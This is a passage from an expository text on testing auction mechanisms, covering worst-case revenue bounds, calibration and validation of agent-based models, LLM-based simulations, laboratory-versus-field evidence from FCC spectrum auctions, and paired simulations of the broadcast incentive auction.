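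A worst-case calculation doesn't require predicting which outcome will occur. In *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond*, Zhang (2026) calculates the lowest average revenue that any coarse correlated equilibrium can produce, whatever the bidders know about the object. In one example, the object is worth the same to every bidder, and its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The table compares the worst case in this example with the worst case for bidders who make full use of their information.

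| Bidders | Worst case, no-regret learners | Worst case, fully rational bidders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.145 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.192 | 0.237 |
| 100 | 0.242 | 0.249 |

With two learners, the worst case is that both bid zero whenever the object is worth less than 0.673. A bidder who always bid slightly more than zero would win all of these objects and gain 0.226 on average, the same as each bidder already earns.

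This bound is good evidence for a seller who needs a minimum revenue, because it comes from a proof that covers every no-regret algorithm. The lowest revenue in a set of simulations is not a guaranteed minimum. But the bound is a poor guide to likely revenue, especially with few bidders. Zhang finds that the worst-case revenue of a second-price auction is zero, which makes the first-price auction safer but doesn't prove that it usually earns more. The bound also doesn't apply if bidders have high regret, as some did in Yang and colleagues' simulations. The advertisers who shaded their bids too little after the switch to first-price auctions also had regret, although their mistakes benefited the seller.

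A designer can also report how revenue develops under a particular learning rule. This is the best option if the real participants will use software that follows that rule, because then it doesn't matter whether play settles. Even so, users may change the result by misreporting their values to the software. In Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price auction, a user with a value of 0.4 who faces a rival with a value of 0.5 gains by telling her program that her value is 1. The program then wins at an average price of about 0.27, whereas with an honest report it would always lose.

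The path one learning rule takes is much weaker evidence about human bidders. Kolumbus and Nisan cite studies in which advertisers' bids are largely consistent with no-regret learning, but many different algorithms are no-regret, and they can lead to very different prices. A tester should at least vary the algorithm, the learning rates and the amount of early experimentation, and report which conclusions still hold. Even these variations may not cover the first months after a launch, when bidders may still be experimenting, as some companies did in the British frequency-response market.

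## Calibrating and validating agent-based models

Calibrating a model means choosing its parameters so that its output matches data. A tester who is unsure which learning rule or distribution of values to simulate can choose the one that best reproduces the results of past auctions. Researchers have calibrated agent-based models of subjects including financial markets, housing and epidemics. A well-calibrated model can still be wrong about what will happen under new rules.

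### Verification, calibration and validation

Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, defines verification as ensuring that the computer program and its implementation are correct. A tester can verify an auction program by running cases with known answers. For example, in a second-price auction between two truthful bidders with values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the winner should pay 1/3 on average. If the average payment is 2/3, the program is probably charging winners their own bids.

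Validation means checking whether a correctly programmed model is accurate enough for its intended use. A model can be valid for one question and invalid for another. A seller who only wants to know whether a third bidder would raise revenue can tolerate a much larger error than one who has borrowed against the proceeds and needs to know how much the sale will raise. Sargent recommends setting the required accuracy before building the model, or soon after starting. Otherwise a tester can decide that whatever error she finds is small enough.

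Validating a model requires data that was not used to calibrate it, because the tester chose the parameters to match the calibration data. One way is to build the model with part of the data and test it on the rest. A more demanding test is to forecast a future outcome and compare the forecast with what happens.

Small samples make bad models hard to reject. Suppose a seller has records of ten first-price auctions, each with two bidders who bid half their values. Revenue averages 0.33 but varies so much from auction to auction that a model predicting an average of 0.40 would pass a standard statistical test more often than not. Sargent calls the chance of accepting an invalid model the "model user's risk" and says it must be kept small.

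A model of a new mechanism is harder to validate because there is no real system to observe yet. Sargent says that it is usually not possible to have high confidence in the model in such cases. The tester can only explore the model's behaviour thoroughly and compare it with that of other models. Data from the old rules can help, but only if participants behave similarly under the new ones.

### How the main methods work

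*Estimating agent-based models* (2020) sorts calibration techniques into minimisation, rejection and regression. To see how they differ, suppose that two bidders in a first-price auction each draw a value uniformly from 0 to 1 and bid a fraction *k* of it. The tester doesn't know that the true *k* is 0.5.

The method of simulated moments works by minimisation. A moment is a summary statistic such as an average or a variance.

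1. Calculate the chosen moments from the real data. Here, bids have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.144.
2. Simulate auctions with a trial value of *k* and calculate the same moments.
3. Add up the weighted squared differences: *Q*(*k*) = Σ *wᵢ* (*mᵢ*(*k*) − *mᵢ*\*)², where *mᵢ*(*k*) is a simulated moment, *mᵢ*\* is the real one and *wᵢ* is its weight.
4. Try other values of *k* until *Q* is as small as possible.

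With *k* = 0.6, simulated bids average 0.30 and have a standard deviation of 0.173. If both weights are 1, *Q* is 0.05² + 0.029², or about 0.003. With *k* = 0.5, *Q* is zero.

In *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, Platt (2019) objects that the choice of moments is arbitrary. If the tester used only the average bid, a model in which everyone bids 0.25 regardless of value would fit perfectly but predict revenue of 0.25 instead of 0.33.

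Approximate Bayesian computation works by rejection. Its simplest version has four steps:

1. Run the model many times with randomly chosen parameters, and record the summary statistics from each run.
2. Measure how far each run's statistics are from the real ones.
3. Discard all but the closest runs, for example the closest 10 per cent.
4. Use the parameters of the remaining runs as an estimate of the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value is given the data.

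If the tester tries 1,000 values of *k* spread evenly from 0 to 1, the closest 100 will lie between about 0.45 and 0.55. Most of that spread may come from the 10 per cent cut-off. With a million real bids, the tester should be far more certain of *k* than this.

Neural posterior estimation is a form of regression. The modeller simulates many auctions with different parameters, then trains a neural network to map each simulation's output to a distribution over the parameters that could have produced it. She then gives the network the real data. *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models* (2026) adds a network that learns to summarise each simulated history, so the modeller doesn't have to choose the moments by hand.

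The network's distributions may be too narrow, which would make the tester overconfident. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) checks for this in a financial-market model. The check simulates data from known parameters, then draws a sample of parameters from the distribution the network produces for that data. Over many repetitions, the true value should be equally likely to take any rank within the sample. If it falls near the top or bottom too often, the distributions are probably too narrow.

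All these methods need many simulation runs. When each run is slow, a tester can train a surrogate, a statistical model that quickly estimates how well a set of parameters fits the data. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) describes several types. Because these estimates have errors, the tester should check the selected parameters by rerunning the full model with them.

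### Comparing calibration methods

*No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters* (2021) compares nine algorithms on 41 models, about half of them agent-based. In each test, the study ran a model with known parameters, treated the output as real data, and used each algorithm to try to recover the parameters. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the algorithm did no better than always guessing the average.

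No algorithm was best overall. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, were best for 77 of the 226 parameters that at least one algorithm could recover. But every algorithm failed on at least one parameter that another recovered reasonably well. Switching from the worst algorithm to the best raised the score by an average of 0.32, while running four times as many simulations raised it by only 0.04.

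In a smaller comparison, Platt reached the firmer conclusion that Bayesian estimation consistently beat methods that minimise a distance. One of those methods compares only the patterns of ups and downs in a series. It estimated a constant as 1 when the true value was 0, because adding a constant to every number leaves those patterns unchanged. A tester who calibrated an auction model this way might reproduce every price movement and still get the price level wrong. The two studies are compatible because the 2021 comparison covered only methods that can reuse a single table of simulation runs, which excludes those Platt tested.

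For mechanism design, the more important finding in *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters* is that 10 of the 21 agent-based models had at least one parameter that no algorithm could recover, with a best score below 0.1. In a model of Ebola policy, for example, the ability to trace cases had little visible effect because the serum's effectiveness and the delay in giving it mattered far more. Not knowing such a parameter may be harmless while policy stays the same, but a tester who wants to simulate an epidemic without the serum would need to know how well cases can be traced.

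### Two models that fit equally well

A whole behavioural model can be as hard to identify as a single parameter. Suppose all of a seller's past first-price auctions had two bidders, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. One model assumes bidders always bid half their value. Another assumes they play the equilibrium, in which each of *n* bidders bids (*n* − 1)/*n* of her value. With two bidders, both models predict the same bids, so no calibration method can separate them. Holding back some auctions for testing doesn't help, because both models will predict those equally well.

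| Number of bidders | Revenue if everyone bids half | Revenue in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

With five bidders, the highest value averages 5/6. The winner pays half of that in the first model and four-fifths in the equilibrium model, which therefore predicts 60 per cent more revenue.

A few three-bidder auctions would probably settle the question, which no number of two-bidder auctions could do. If bidders follow the equilibrium, 58 per cent of three-bidder auctions will include a bid above 0.5, which is impossible if everyone bids half their value. Five three-bidder auctions would then have almost a 99 per cent chance of ruling out the half-value model. They would not prove the equilibrium model, since some other rule could match it with two or three bidders and differ with five.

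Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta note in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* that a great many combinations of parameters can produce identical output. They add that calibration encourages modellers to focus on what is easy to measure, while the reasoning behind people's decisions usually goes unobserved. Auction records, for example, include every bid but seldom the bidder's reasons for making it.

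### Canada's 3800 MHz auction

In autumn 2023, the Canadian government sold 4,099 licences for radio spectrum in the 3800 MHz band to 20 companies, using a clock auction with separate prices for each area. In *Beyond Revenue and Welfare*, Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues (2025) used the published bids to estimate what would have happened if the auction had rewarded companies for building their networks faster.

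Their behavioural model makes three simplifying assumptions:

- Companies are myopic. In each round they choose the bundle of licences that gives them the largest gain at current prices, and ignore how their bids might affect later prices.
- They consider only bundles that they bid for in the real auction.
- Once they reduce their demand for a licence, they do not increase it again. The researchers removed such reversals from the data.

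If a company chose one bundle over another at given prices, the researchers inferred that the chosen bundle offered at least as large a gain, which gave an inequality between the company's values for the two bundles. They used a linear program to find the lowest values that satisfied these inequalities, with penalties where a company's choices were inconsistent. They then simulated the auction with those values, and repeated the procedure for a 2021 auction of 3500 MHz licences.

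| | Real auction | Simulated auction |
|---|---|---|
| 3800 MHz: licences sold | 4,099 | 4,088 |
| 3800 MHz: revenue | C$2.03bn | C$1.90bn (6% lower) |
| 3500 MHz: licences sold | 14,066 | 14,077 |
| 3500 MHz: revenue | C$8.83bn | C$7.92bn (10% lower) |

In each auction, the researchers compared the final bundles of five leading companies, and four of the five matched exactly. Revenue was too low at least partly because the researchers had chosen the lowest values consistent with the bids.

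The match between allocations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose values that made each company's real bids its best choices and left out any bundle it never bid for. They acknowledge that this comes close to overfitting, but argue that it doesn't matter because they want to analyse only this auction. However, changing the rules creates a different auction, even with the same companies. The half-value model also reproduces every two-bidder auction perfectly.

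In the proposed auction, each licence comes with a low, medium or high obligation to build. A company that chooses the high level has five years to reach the coverage it would normally have 20 years to achieve. In return, the price of the high version rises only when demand for that version exceeds supply, while the price of the low version rises whenever total demand exceeds supply. With five simulated companies, this design extended coverage to 3.3 million more people within five years. Revenue was about 16 per cent lower than in a simulation of the standard auction with the same five companies.

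No company had ever bid for these new versions, so the simulation relied on estimated costs of towers and fibre. The old bids also don't show the most that a winner would have paid. A company that won a licence at a price of 8 in the real auction might have been willing to pay 8 or 20, because the auction stopped before it had to drop out. Suppose the low-obligation and high-obligation versions both start at 4, only the low-obligation price rises, and meeting the high obligation costs an extra 5. A company with a value of 8 will never choose the high-obligation version, which would cost it 9 in total. A company with a value of 20 will switch to it once the low-obligation price passes 9. The study uses the lowest value that fits the old bids, so it may underestimate how many companies would accept high obligations.

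The new rules also give companies a reason not to bid myopically, because demand for high-obligation licences can raise the price that rivals pay for low-obligation ones without raising the price of the high-obligation ones. The simulated companies never exploit this deliberately, but Jalili Shani and colleagues cite research finding that bidders in an earlier Canadian auction often departed from straightforward bidding. The estimated gain in coverage was 3,331,585 people under all four sets of cost assumptions they tried, which shows that the result doesn't depend much on those costs. However, all four simulations used the same behavioural model.

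The study gives reasonable support for the claim that some companies would build faster in exchange for cheaper licences, but the figures of 3.3 million people and 16 per cent are much less secure. A tougher test would estimate values from the early rounds and use them to predict the later ones. An even better test would use bids from before and after a real rule change.

### Whether language models make validation easier

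A tester who uses language models still has to show that the simulated bids resemble real ones. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed how researchers validate social simulations built on language models. Many studies relied entirely on people's judgement of whether the behaviour seemed believable. Even the most rigorous did not adequately show that their output was accurate enough for its purpose.

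Larooij and Törnberg expect language models to make the old problems worse. A model's answers are hard to explain and often exaggerate stereotypes of the group it is meant to represent. A model may also repeat events from its training text instead of simulating them. For example, a model asked to bid as a Canadian phone company in the 2023 auction may have been trained on reports of the result. Matching that result would then be weak evidence that it could predict a new auction.

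Comparing a simulation with measurements of real behaviour can reveal errors even when the simulation looks plausible. Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, simulated about 12,000 people leaving a university graduation ceremony and compared the results with video from two years. They tried many parameter settings for each version of the model so that the comparison would not depend on one lucky or unlucky choice. Adding language models to a conventional crowd simulation made its predictions of people's direction of movement more accurate, but its predictions of where people were and when less accurate. A redesigned version recovered the spatial accuracy, improved the timing and kept much of the gain in direction.

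Even without real data, a tester can check whether a result depends on arbitrary choices. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check using a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told the language models to be strategic and maximise their payoff, and changed only the layout of these instructions. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with bulleted instructions than with plain prose.

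| Model | Largest change in cooperation from the description's layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 point |

Changing how the game's history was presented had only small effects. In a second simulation, of 100 users on a social network, showing each user ten recommended posts instead of five increased the share of interactions between people with similar views from 54 to 57 per cent. The number of recommended posts is a feature of real social networks, so this increase may also occur in them. The layout of a description has no counterpart in the situation being modelled, so a result that depends on it is an artefact. Someone testing an auction could check for such artefacts by rewording the rules without changing their meaning and seeing whether the bids change.

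Ye and colleagues want these audits to be as strong as the claim the simulation is meant to support. A simulation that only suggests hypotheses needs modest checks, one that explains why something happens needs more, and one that guides policy needs the most. By that standard, a government using a simulation to choose between two auction formats should demand the strictest audit. Passing that audit wouldn't show that the simulation is accurate, because a model can give the same wrong answer however the tester words the question.

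In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) assessed their own simulation against Sargent's framework and a hierarchy of evidence that Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023) adapted for language-model simulations. They simulated companies whose AI systems take public tests. Language models made the organisations' decisions, while consumers followed fixed rules. Keeping the test questions secret brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most tests, but further from it on a few. The researchers ran a purely rule-based version many times to establish the direction and ordering of effects, and ran the language-model version fewer times, mainly to examine the reasoning behind decisions. They present the results as hypotheses for others to test, not as predictions.

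## What the move from laboratory to field teaches

A laboratory auction is closer to a real one than a simulation is, because its bidders are people who keep the money they make. Even so, economists have argued for decades over whether laboratory results hold in the field. A designer who relies on simulated bidders faces the same question, and must also ask whether those bidders behave like people.

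### Parallelism and its critics

In 1982 Vernon Smith, who later shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for his laboratory experiments, stated the optimistic view as a principle of parallelism, which holds that what economists learn about people and institutions in laboratory markets also applies outside them wherever similar conditions hold. Charles Plott added that laboratory markets are simple but real, since real people follow real rules for real profit, so a theory that claims to cover all markets should work in these too.

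It is hard to know which conditions have to be similar. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) name five things besides money that affect behaviour and may differ between laboratory and field: moral concerns, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. They add that experiments restrict people's options and seldom last more than a few hours. They liken their argument to the Lucas critique.

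In their model, a person who takes action *a* gets a total benefit of

*U*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*).

*W* is the benefit from money, which depends on the stakes *v*. *M* is the moral cost or benefit, which also depends on social norms *n* and scrutiny *s*. More scrutiny should make people more generous.

List compared how baseball card dealers behaved in the laboratory and at a card show. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although the rules did not require it. At the show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment, this generosity largely disappeared unless a dealer's reputation was at risk.

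A short list of options can mislead experimenters. In the dictator game, a subject receives, say, $10 and decides how much to give a stranger. Many give substantial amounts, but they give little when the rules also let them take up to $10 from the stranger.

Levitt and List expect their concerns to matter most where behaviour has a strong moral component. Shading a bid has almost no moral component, so in auction experiments the limited choice of actions, the short duration and the inexperience of student bidders seem more worrying than scrutiny. Collusion may be an exception, since subjects may be less willing to cheat while an experimenter is watching.

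In a reply first circulated in 2011, Colin Camerer argued that most experiments aim to test general theories, not to imitate a particular market. Where experimenters had deliberately matched the laboratory closely to the field, he found no replicated case of results failing to carry over. In one of his comparisons, Brazilian fishermen who cooperated more in an experiment also used fishing gear that let more young animals escape. Both sides could cite Benz and Meier's study of charitable donations. People who gave more in the laboratory tended to give more outside it, but those who had never given to the charities in the study still gave away 60 per cent of their laboratory money.

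Judd Kessler and Lise Vesterlund argued that this debate put too much emphasis on the size of effects. An experiment has quantitative validity if the size of its effect holds outside the laboratory, and qualitative validity if the direction does. They thought most experimenters claim only qualitative validity. That is enough to claim that one auction format beats another, but a seller who has to forecast revenue needs quantitative validity.

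### Following the same people out of the laboratory

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, had people play seven games about generosity, trust and cooperation, and later staged situations outside the laboratory in which the same people could give money or help someone. Behaviour in the games did little to explain who gave or helped. The two researchers later pooled the results of earlier studies. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, report that only 39.7 per cent of the correlations between laboratory and field behaviour were statistically significant, and that the average correlation was 0.14. At that size, one behaviour accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in the other.

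Wang and Navarro-Martinez then made a dictator game progressively more like a field situation in which a woman collected for charity in a university square. They replaced the student recipient with someone in real need, made participants earn the money first, and had them meet someone face to face. The game became a much better predictor of donations in the square, but not of whether the same people would follow an emailed link about volunteering. Making a test more realistic therefore helps predict behaviour in the situation it imitates, but may not help in others.

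These correlations show whether the people who are generous in the laboratory are also the generous ones outside it. A mechanism designer usually wants to know whether a change of rules has the same effect in both places. Suppose a new rule lowers every bid by 10 per cent in both. The experiment then predicts the effect perfectly, even if the subjects who bid high in the laboratory are not the ones who bid high in the field. The figure of 0.14 is therefore poor evidence for or against auction experiments.

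### Test beds for spectrum auctions

Economists call a laboratory trial of a proposed mechanism a test bed. Before the first US spectrum auctions in 1994, Plott and others at the California Institute of Technology ran trial auctions with paid subjects. The trials helped persuade the FCC that an untried format could work and helped check the auction software.

Earlier experiments had revealed a problem that later appeared in the field. In 1988, Kevin McCabe, Stephen Rassenti and Smith sold four identical units to ten bidders, using ascending auctions that Vickrey had suggested. In theory, bidders should raise the price by the smallest possible amount. The subjects often raised it by much more, sometimes so far that not all four units could sell. Banks, Olson and colleagues report in *Theory, Experiment and the Federal Communications Commission Spectrum Auctions* that this "jump bidding" also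 occurred in each of the first three FCC auctions. Standard theory treats it as irrational, so a simulation with equilibrium bidders would probably have missed it. The experimenters also found that they could remedy the problem by letting a clock raise the price. In 43 of 44 clock auctions, the units went to the bidders who valued them most.

Congress later ordered an independent evaluation of the FCC's auction, including experiments. In the FCC's format, companies bid on individual licences over many rounds. A company that needs neighbouring licences may win only some of them and be left with an expensive partial set. The consultancy Charles River Associates had designed an alternative that allowed bids on packages of licences.

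Banks and colleagues tested both formats in 1999 with students at the University of Arizona, who had at least five hours of training. Each auction offered ten licences. In some auctions the licences were worth no more together than apart, and in others they had low, medium or high synergies. Efficiency is the licences' total value to their winners, as a share of the highest total possible.

| | Individual bids | Package bids |
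|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, no synergies | 96.6% | 99.2% |
| Efficiency, low synergies | 80.6% | 96.2% |
| Efficiency, medium synergies | 79.0% | 96.1% |
| Efficiency, high synergies | 77.1% | 98.0% |
| Revenue as a share of highest possible value, high synergies | 105% | 90% |
| Average number of rounds | 8.9 | 29.3 |

The FCC's format was less efficient but raised more money, because bidders overpaid for incomplete sets. Their losses ranged from 4 to 35 per cent of revenue. A seller who cared only about revenue would have preferred this format, at least until winners went bankrupt and began to default.

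The economists then looked for conditions in which package bidding would do badly. In one test, a single bidder wanted all five licences in a group and the others wanted one each. The small bidders could win only if their separate bids added up to more than the large bidder's, so each had a reason to let the others pay. Package bidding averaged 94 per cent efficiency in seven such auctions, while the FCC's format reached 100 per cent in all three. Three auctions is a very small sample, but Banks and colleagues concluded that choosing between the formats might require more knowledge of bidders' values than anyone could obtain in advance.

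The subjects also found an exploit. Suppose Ivy values licences A, B, C and D together at 800, Jack values A and B at 500, and Kim values C and D at 500. Jack and Kim should win because their values total 1,000, and they currently lead with bids of 50 each.

1. Ivy bids 600 for all four licences, and also 500 for A and B alone.
2. Her second bid cannot win, because 500 plus Kim's 50 is less than 600. But Jack must beat it to keep bidding on A and B, and he would lose money if he did.
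3. Jack uses his bidding rights on other licences.
4. Ivy cancels her bid for A and B. Kim cannot beat 600 alone, so Ivy wins everything.

Banks and colleagues saw this tactic in several auctions. It would have appeared in a simulation only if the strategy menu included bids that a bidder intends to cancel.

The experiments are weaker evidence about how large an effect will be. Even without synergies, subjects using the FCC's format paid on average 31 to 45 per cent more than the competitive equilibrium prices, depending on the detailed rules. Nobody knows whether telecoms companies would have overpaid by as much.

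Banks and colleagues argue that the FCC learned at great expense what experimenters already knew, and that designers should make their elementary mistakes in the laboratory. Two of those colleagues, Smith and Rassenti, were defending their own method, but jump bidding is a good example of parallelism between laboratory and field, because the experiments came first. The two settings agree qualitatively, in the kind of behaviour they produce. The causes may differ, since an impatient student and a company trying to intimidate a rival can make the same bid.

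### One format tested on programs and on people

When wireless carriers bid for the spectrum cleared in the broadcast incentive auction, the FCC saved time by treating similar licences in a region as interchangeable blocks. A carrier could drop a block only if enough others wanted it. A carrier that tried to switch blocks could therefore end up committed to both and exceed its budget.

*A Computational and Experimental Examination of the FCC Incentive Auction* (Gantner, 2020) compared this format with a variant of the FCC's older auction, in which bidders can exceed their budgets only by deliberately bidding too much. The simulations used several bidding rules and up to 70 bidders. In the experiment, each of 26 six-person groups took part in ten auctions for 15 licences. The table shows how much better the variant of the older format did.

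| Gain over the incentive auction's format | Simulation, small | Simulation, national | Human subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to winners, excluding bankrupt bidders | 4.3% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Value to winners, including bankrupt bidders | 1.0% | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Revenue if bankrupt bidders pay nothing | 9.0% | 19.9% | 8.4% |
| Revenue if bankrupt bidders pay in full | 5.6% | 13.4% | 6.5% |

Both tests rank the formats the same way, but for different reasons. Counting the bankrupt bidders' licences removes about two-thirds of the gain in value in the national simulation, but only about a fifth in the experiment. No simulated bidder went over budget in the older format's variant, whereas about 4 per cent of human bidders did in each format.

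Gantner suspects that some subjects overspent on purpose to keep the right to bid on more licences later. The penalty for overspending was mild. A subject who ended an auction over budget earned nothing from it, while a real carrier that cannot pay loses its deposit.

The difference matters for fixing the format. If the FCC found a way to prevent accidental overspending, the simulation suggests that most of the loss of value would disappear, while the experiment suggests that most would remain. Either prediction could be wrong, because bidders might behave differently once the risk was gone.

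The two tests also gave different results on speed, which was the FCC's reason for changing the format. In the national simulations, the older format's variant took an average of 325 rounds, compared with 102 for the incentive auction's format. In the experiment, there was no significant difference. Each product in the experiment had only one unit, so the incentive auction's format had no similar licences to group together and lost its main advantage.

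### Which differences change the effect

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed transportability analysis to work out when an effect measured in one setting can be calculated for another. In the simplest case, the two settings differ only in how common some characteristic *z* is. Then

*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) *P*\*(*z*), summed over all values of *z*.

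Here *P* is a probability in the laboratory, *P*\* is a probability in the field, *y* is the outcome, and do(*x*) means setting the rules to *x*. In words, the designer measures the effect separately for each value of *z*, then weights the results by how common each value is in the field.

In the evaluation for Congress, package bidding raised efficiency by 2.6 percentage points when there were no synergies and by 20.9 points when synergies were high. A laboratory test with equal numbers of both cases would show an average gain of 11.8 points. If only a tenth of real sales had high synergies and the rest had none, the expected gain would be 0.9 × 2.6 + 0.1 × 20.9, or 4.4 points. If most real sales resembled the stress test in which package bidding did worse than the alternative, it could also do worse overall.

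The calculation requires that *z* include every difference that changes the effect. Pearl and Bareinboim check this by drawing a diagram of causes and marking each variable that works differently in the two settings. If a marked variable can still influence the outcome once *z* is fixed, reweighting is not enough. For example, real bidders may hire advisers who find an exploit in one format. The designer cannot estimate the size of that effect by reweighting experiments that had no advisers.

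Some differences between the laboratory and the field do not affect how auction formats rank. If higher stakes make people bid 5 per cent more in both formats, an experiment with low stakes will underestimate revenue but still rank the formats correctly. A designer who wants only a ranking can therefore concentrate on differences that would help one format more than the other.

A simulation shares some of the laboratory's differences from the field, removes others and adds one of its own.

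| Difference from the field | Laboratory | Simulation with programmed bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Tester assigns the values | Yes | Shared |
| Few possible actions and no linked markets | Yes | Shared, often with a shorter menu |
| Scrutiny by an experimenter | Yes | Removed |
| Few bidders and licences | Yes | Removed, if computing power allows |
| Only a few hours to learn | Yes | Removed |
| Tester decides how bidders choose | No | Added |

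A simulation can run for longer and at a larger scale than a laboratory experiment, which is a real advantage. Some advertisers were still shading their bids too little three months after their auctions changed to first-price rules, and no laboratory session lasts that long. But a simulation achieves this only by assuming how bidders choose and learn. Jump bidding, Ivy's cancelled bid and deliberate overspending all came from subjects doing things the designers had not planned for.

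A designer can test the added assumption separately by giving simulated bidders the same rules, values and information as laboratory subjects and comparing the results, as researchers have begun to do with language models. If the programs rank two formats differently from the subjects, the likely cause is how the programs choose bids, since little else differs. If the programs and subjects agree, the designer still has to check the ways both tests differ from the field. In Gantner's study, the tester assigned the bidders' values in both tests, so the agreement between the tests is not evidence that real carriers' values were similar.

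## Whether mechanism rankings survive a change of behavioural model

A designer choosing between two rules may need to know only which is better. An error that affects both equally doesn't change the ranking, but some errors reverse it. In the two-bidder example, a first-price auction raises 2*k*/3 on average if both bidders bid a fraction *k* of their values, and a second-price auction raises 1/3 on average if they bid truthfully. The first-price auction therefore earns more if *k* is above one half and less if it is below.

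Mechanism *A* robustly beats mechanism *B* if its average revenue is higher under every plausible model of participants' values and behaviour. For a tester who is sure that *k* lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the ranking is robust. It is no longer robust if she accepts that *k* could also be 0.4, because the ranking does not hold at that value.

### Changing one rule at a time

In a paired simulation, the tester draws a set of participants, runs them through both versions of the mechanism, records the difference, and repeats this with new draws. Both versions get the same participants in each draw, so the difference can't be due to one version having richer bidders.

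Using the same draws to test both rules makes small effects much easier to detect. Suppose the cost of an auction has a standard deviation of $500 million across draws under each of two rules, and the true difference in average cost is $100 million. With 50 draws for one rule and 50 separate draws for the other, the standard error of the estimated difference is also $100 million, so the tester could easily miss the effect. If she uses the same 50 draws for both, and the two costs have a correlation of 0.98, the standard error falls to $14 million.

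The paired bidders should have the same values and the same way of choosing bids, but their bids may have to change with the rule. Pairing removes chance differences between the bidders drawn for each rule, but a wrong behavioural model can still bias every pair in the same direction.

### Redesigning the incentive auction

In *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues used paired simulations to test which parts of the broadcast incentive auction were worth having. The team included Milgrom and Segal, who had advised the FCC on the design. Their simulator covered 1,813 stations across the mainland United States and included the VHF band, which is less desirable than the UHF band the FCC wanted to clear. Instead of going off the air, a UHF station could accept a smaller payment to move to VHF, and the FCC could make room by paying a VHF station to stop broadcasting.

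The team used two models of what stations were worth:

- The cash-flow model is the one that Doraszelski and colleagues used in their study of withholding.
- The bid-data model multiplies the population a station reaches by a random number of dollars per person. The team fitted the distribution of that number to the real bids, which the FCC published two years after the auction.

Nearly every UHF station takes part under the cash-flow model, but only 60 per cent do under the bid-data model. The team counted 64 per cent in the real auction. The close match is weak evidence for the bid-data model, because the team built it from the same auction's bids.

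Under both models, each station bids truthfully and myopically, taking whichever current offer is most profitable. The team measured cost (the total paid to stations) and value loss (the total value stations lose by going off the air or moving to a worse band). Most comparisons used 50 paired draws and a fixed target of 84 MHz, so that no rule could appear cheaper by clearing less spectrum.

| Comparison, with VHF included unless stated | Cost, cash-flow model | Cost, bid-data model | Value loss, cash-flow model | Value loss, bid-data model |
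|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out VHF instead of including it | +23% | +32% | +5% | +12% |
| Four stages instead of starting at the final target | +50% | +19% | +26% | +14% |
| Equal scores for all stations instead of the FCC's scores | nearly +50% | −12% | +25% | −6% |

Including VHF made the auction cheaper under both models. The team had assumed that a UHF station would keep about two-thirds of its value in the upper part of the VHF band and one-third in the lower part. When they tried other fractions, the saving ranged from 14 to 26 per cent.

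Solvers are the programs that check whether a station still fits into the remaining channels, and their ranking was even more stable. A solver that runs out of time can freeze a station at an unnecessarily high price. Replacing the FCC's custom solver with the best off-the-shelf one raised average cost by 22 to 45 per cent, depending on the value model and the bands included. The custom solver did better in every simulation.

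### Why the scoring result reversed

The FCC's scores set lower prices for stations that reached fewer people, on the theory that their owners would accept less. Those owners fought the rule. Whether the rule saves money depends on how a station's value varies with the population it reaches.

Suppose the FCC must buy one of two stations and both owners bid truthfully. The small station is worth 20 to its owner and the large one 100. If both owners are offered the same falling price, the large station's owner withdraws at 100 and the FCC buys the small station for 100. If the small station's price is always half the large one's, the large station's owner still withdraws at 100, but the FCC pays only 50 for the small station.

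Now suppose the small station is worth 60 and the large one 80. With equal prices, the FCC buys the small station for 80. With the half-price rule, the small station withdraws when its price falls to 60 and the large one's price is 120. The FCC then pays 120 and takes the more valuable station off the air.

The simulations produced the same kind of reversal. With VHF included, scoring stations by population raised average cost by 5 per cent under the bid-data model, but dropping population scoring raised average cost by 39 per cent under the cash-flow model. Newman and colleagues concluded that they had no robust evidence for population scoring.

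Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues had found support for the FCC's scores in an earlier study, *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2018), which simulated 218 stations around New York with one value model and five sets of values. Auctions with the scores cost 69 per cent as much as auctions without them, and a naive solver raised costs by 73 per cent. Only the benefit of a good solver held up under the second value model.

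### The bidding assumption that both models shared

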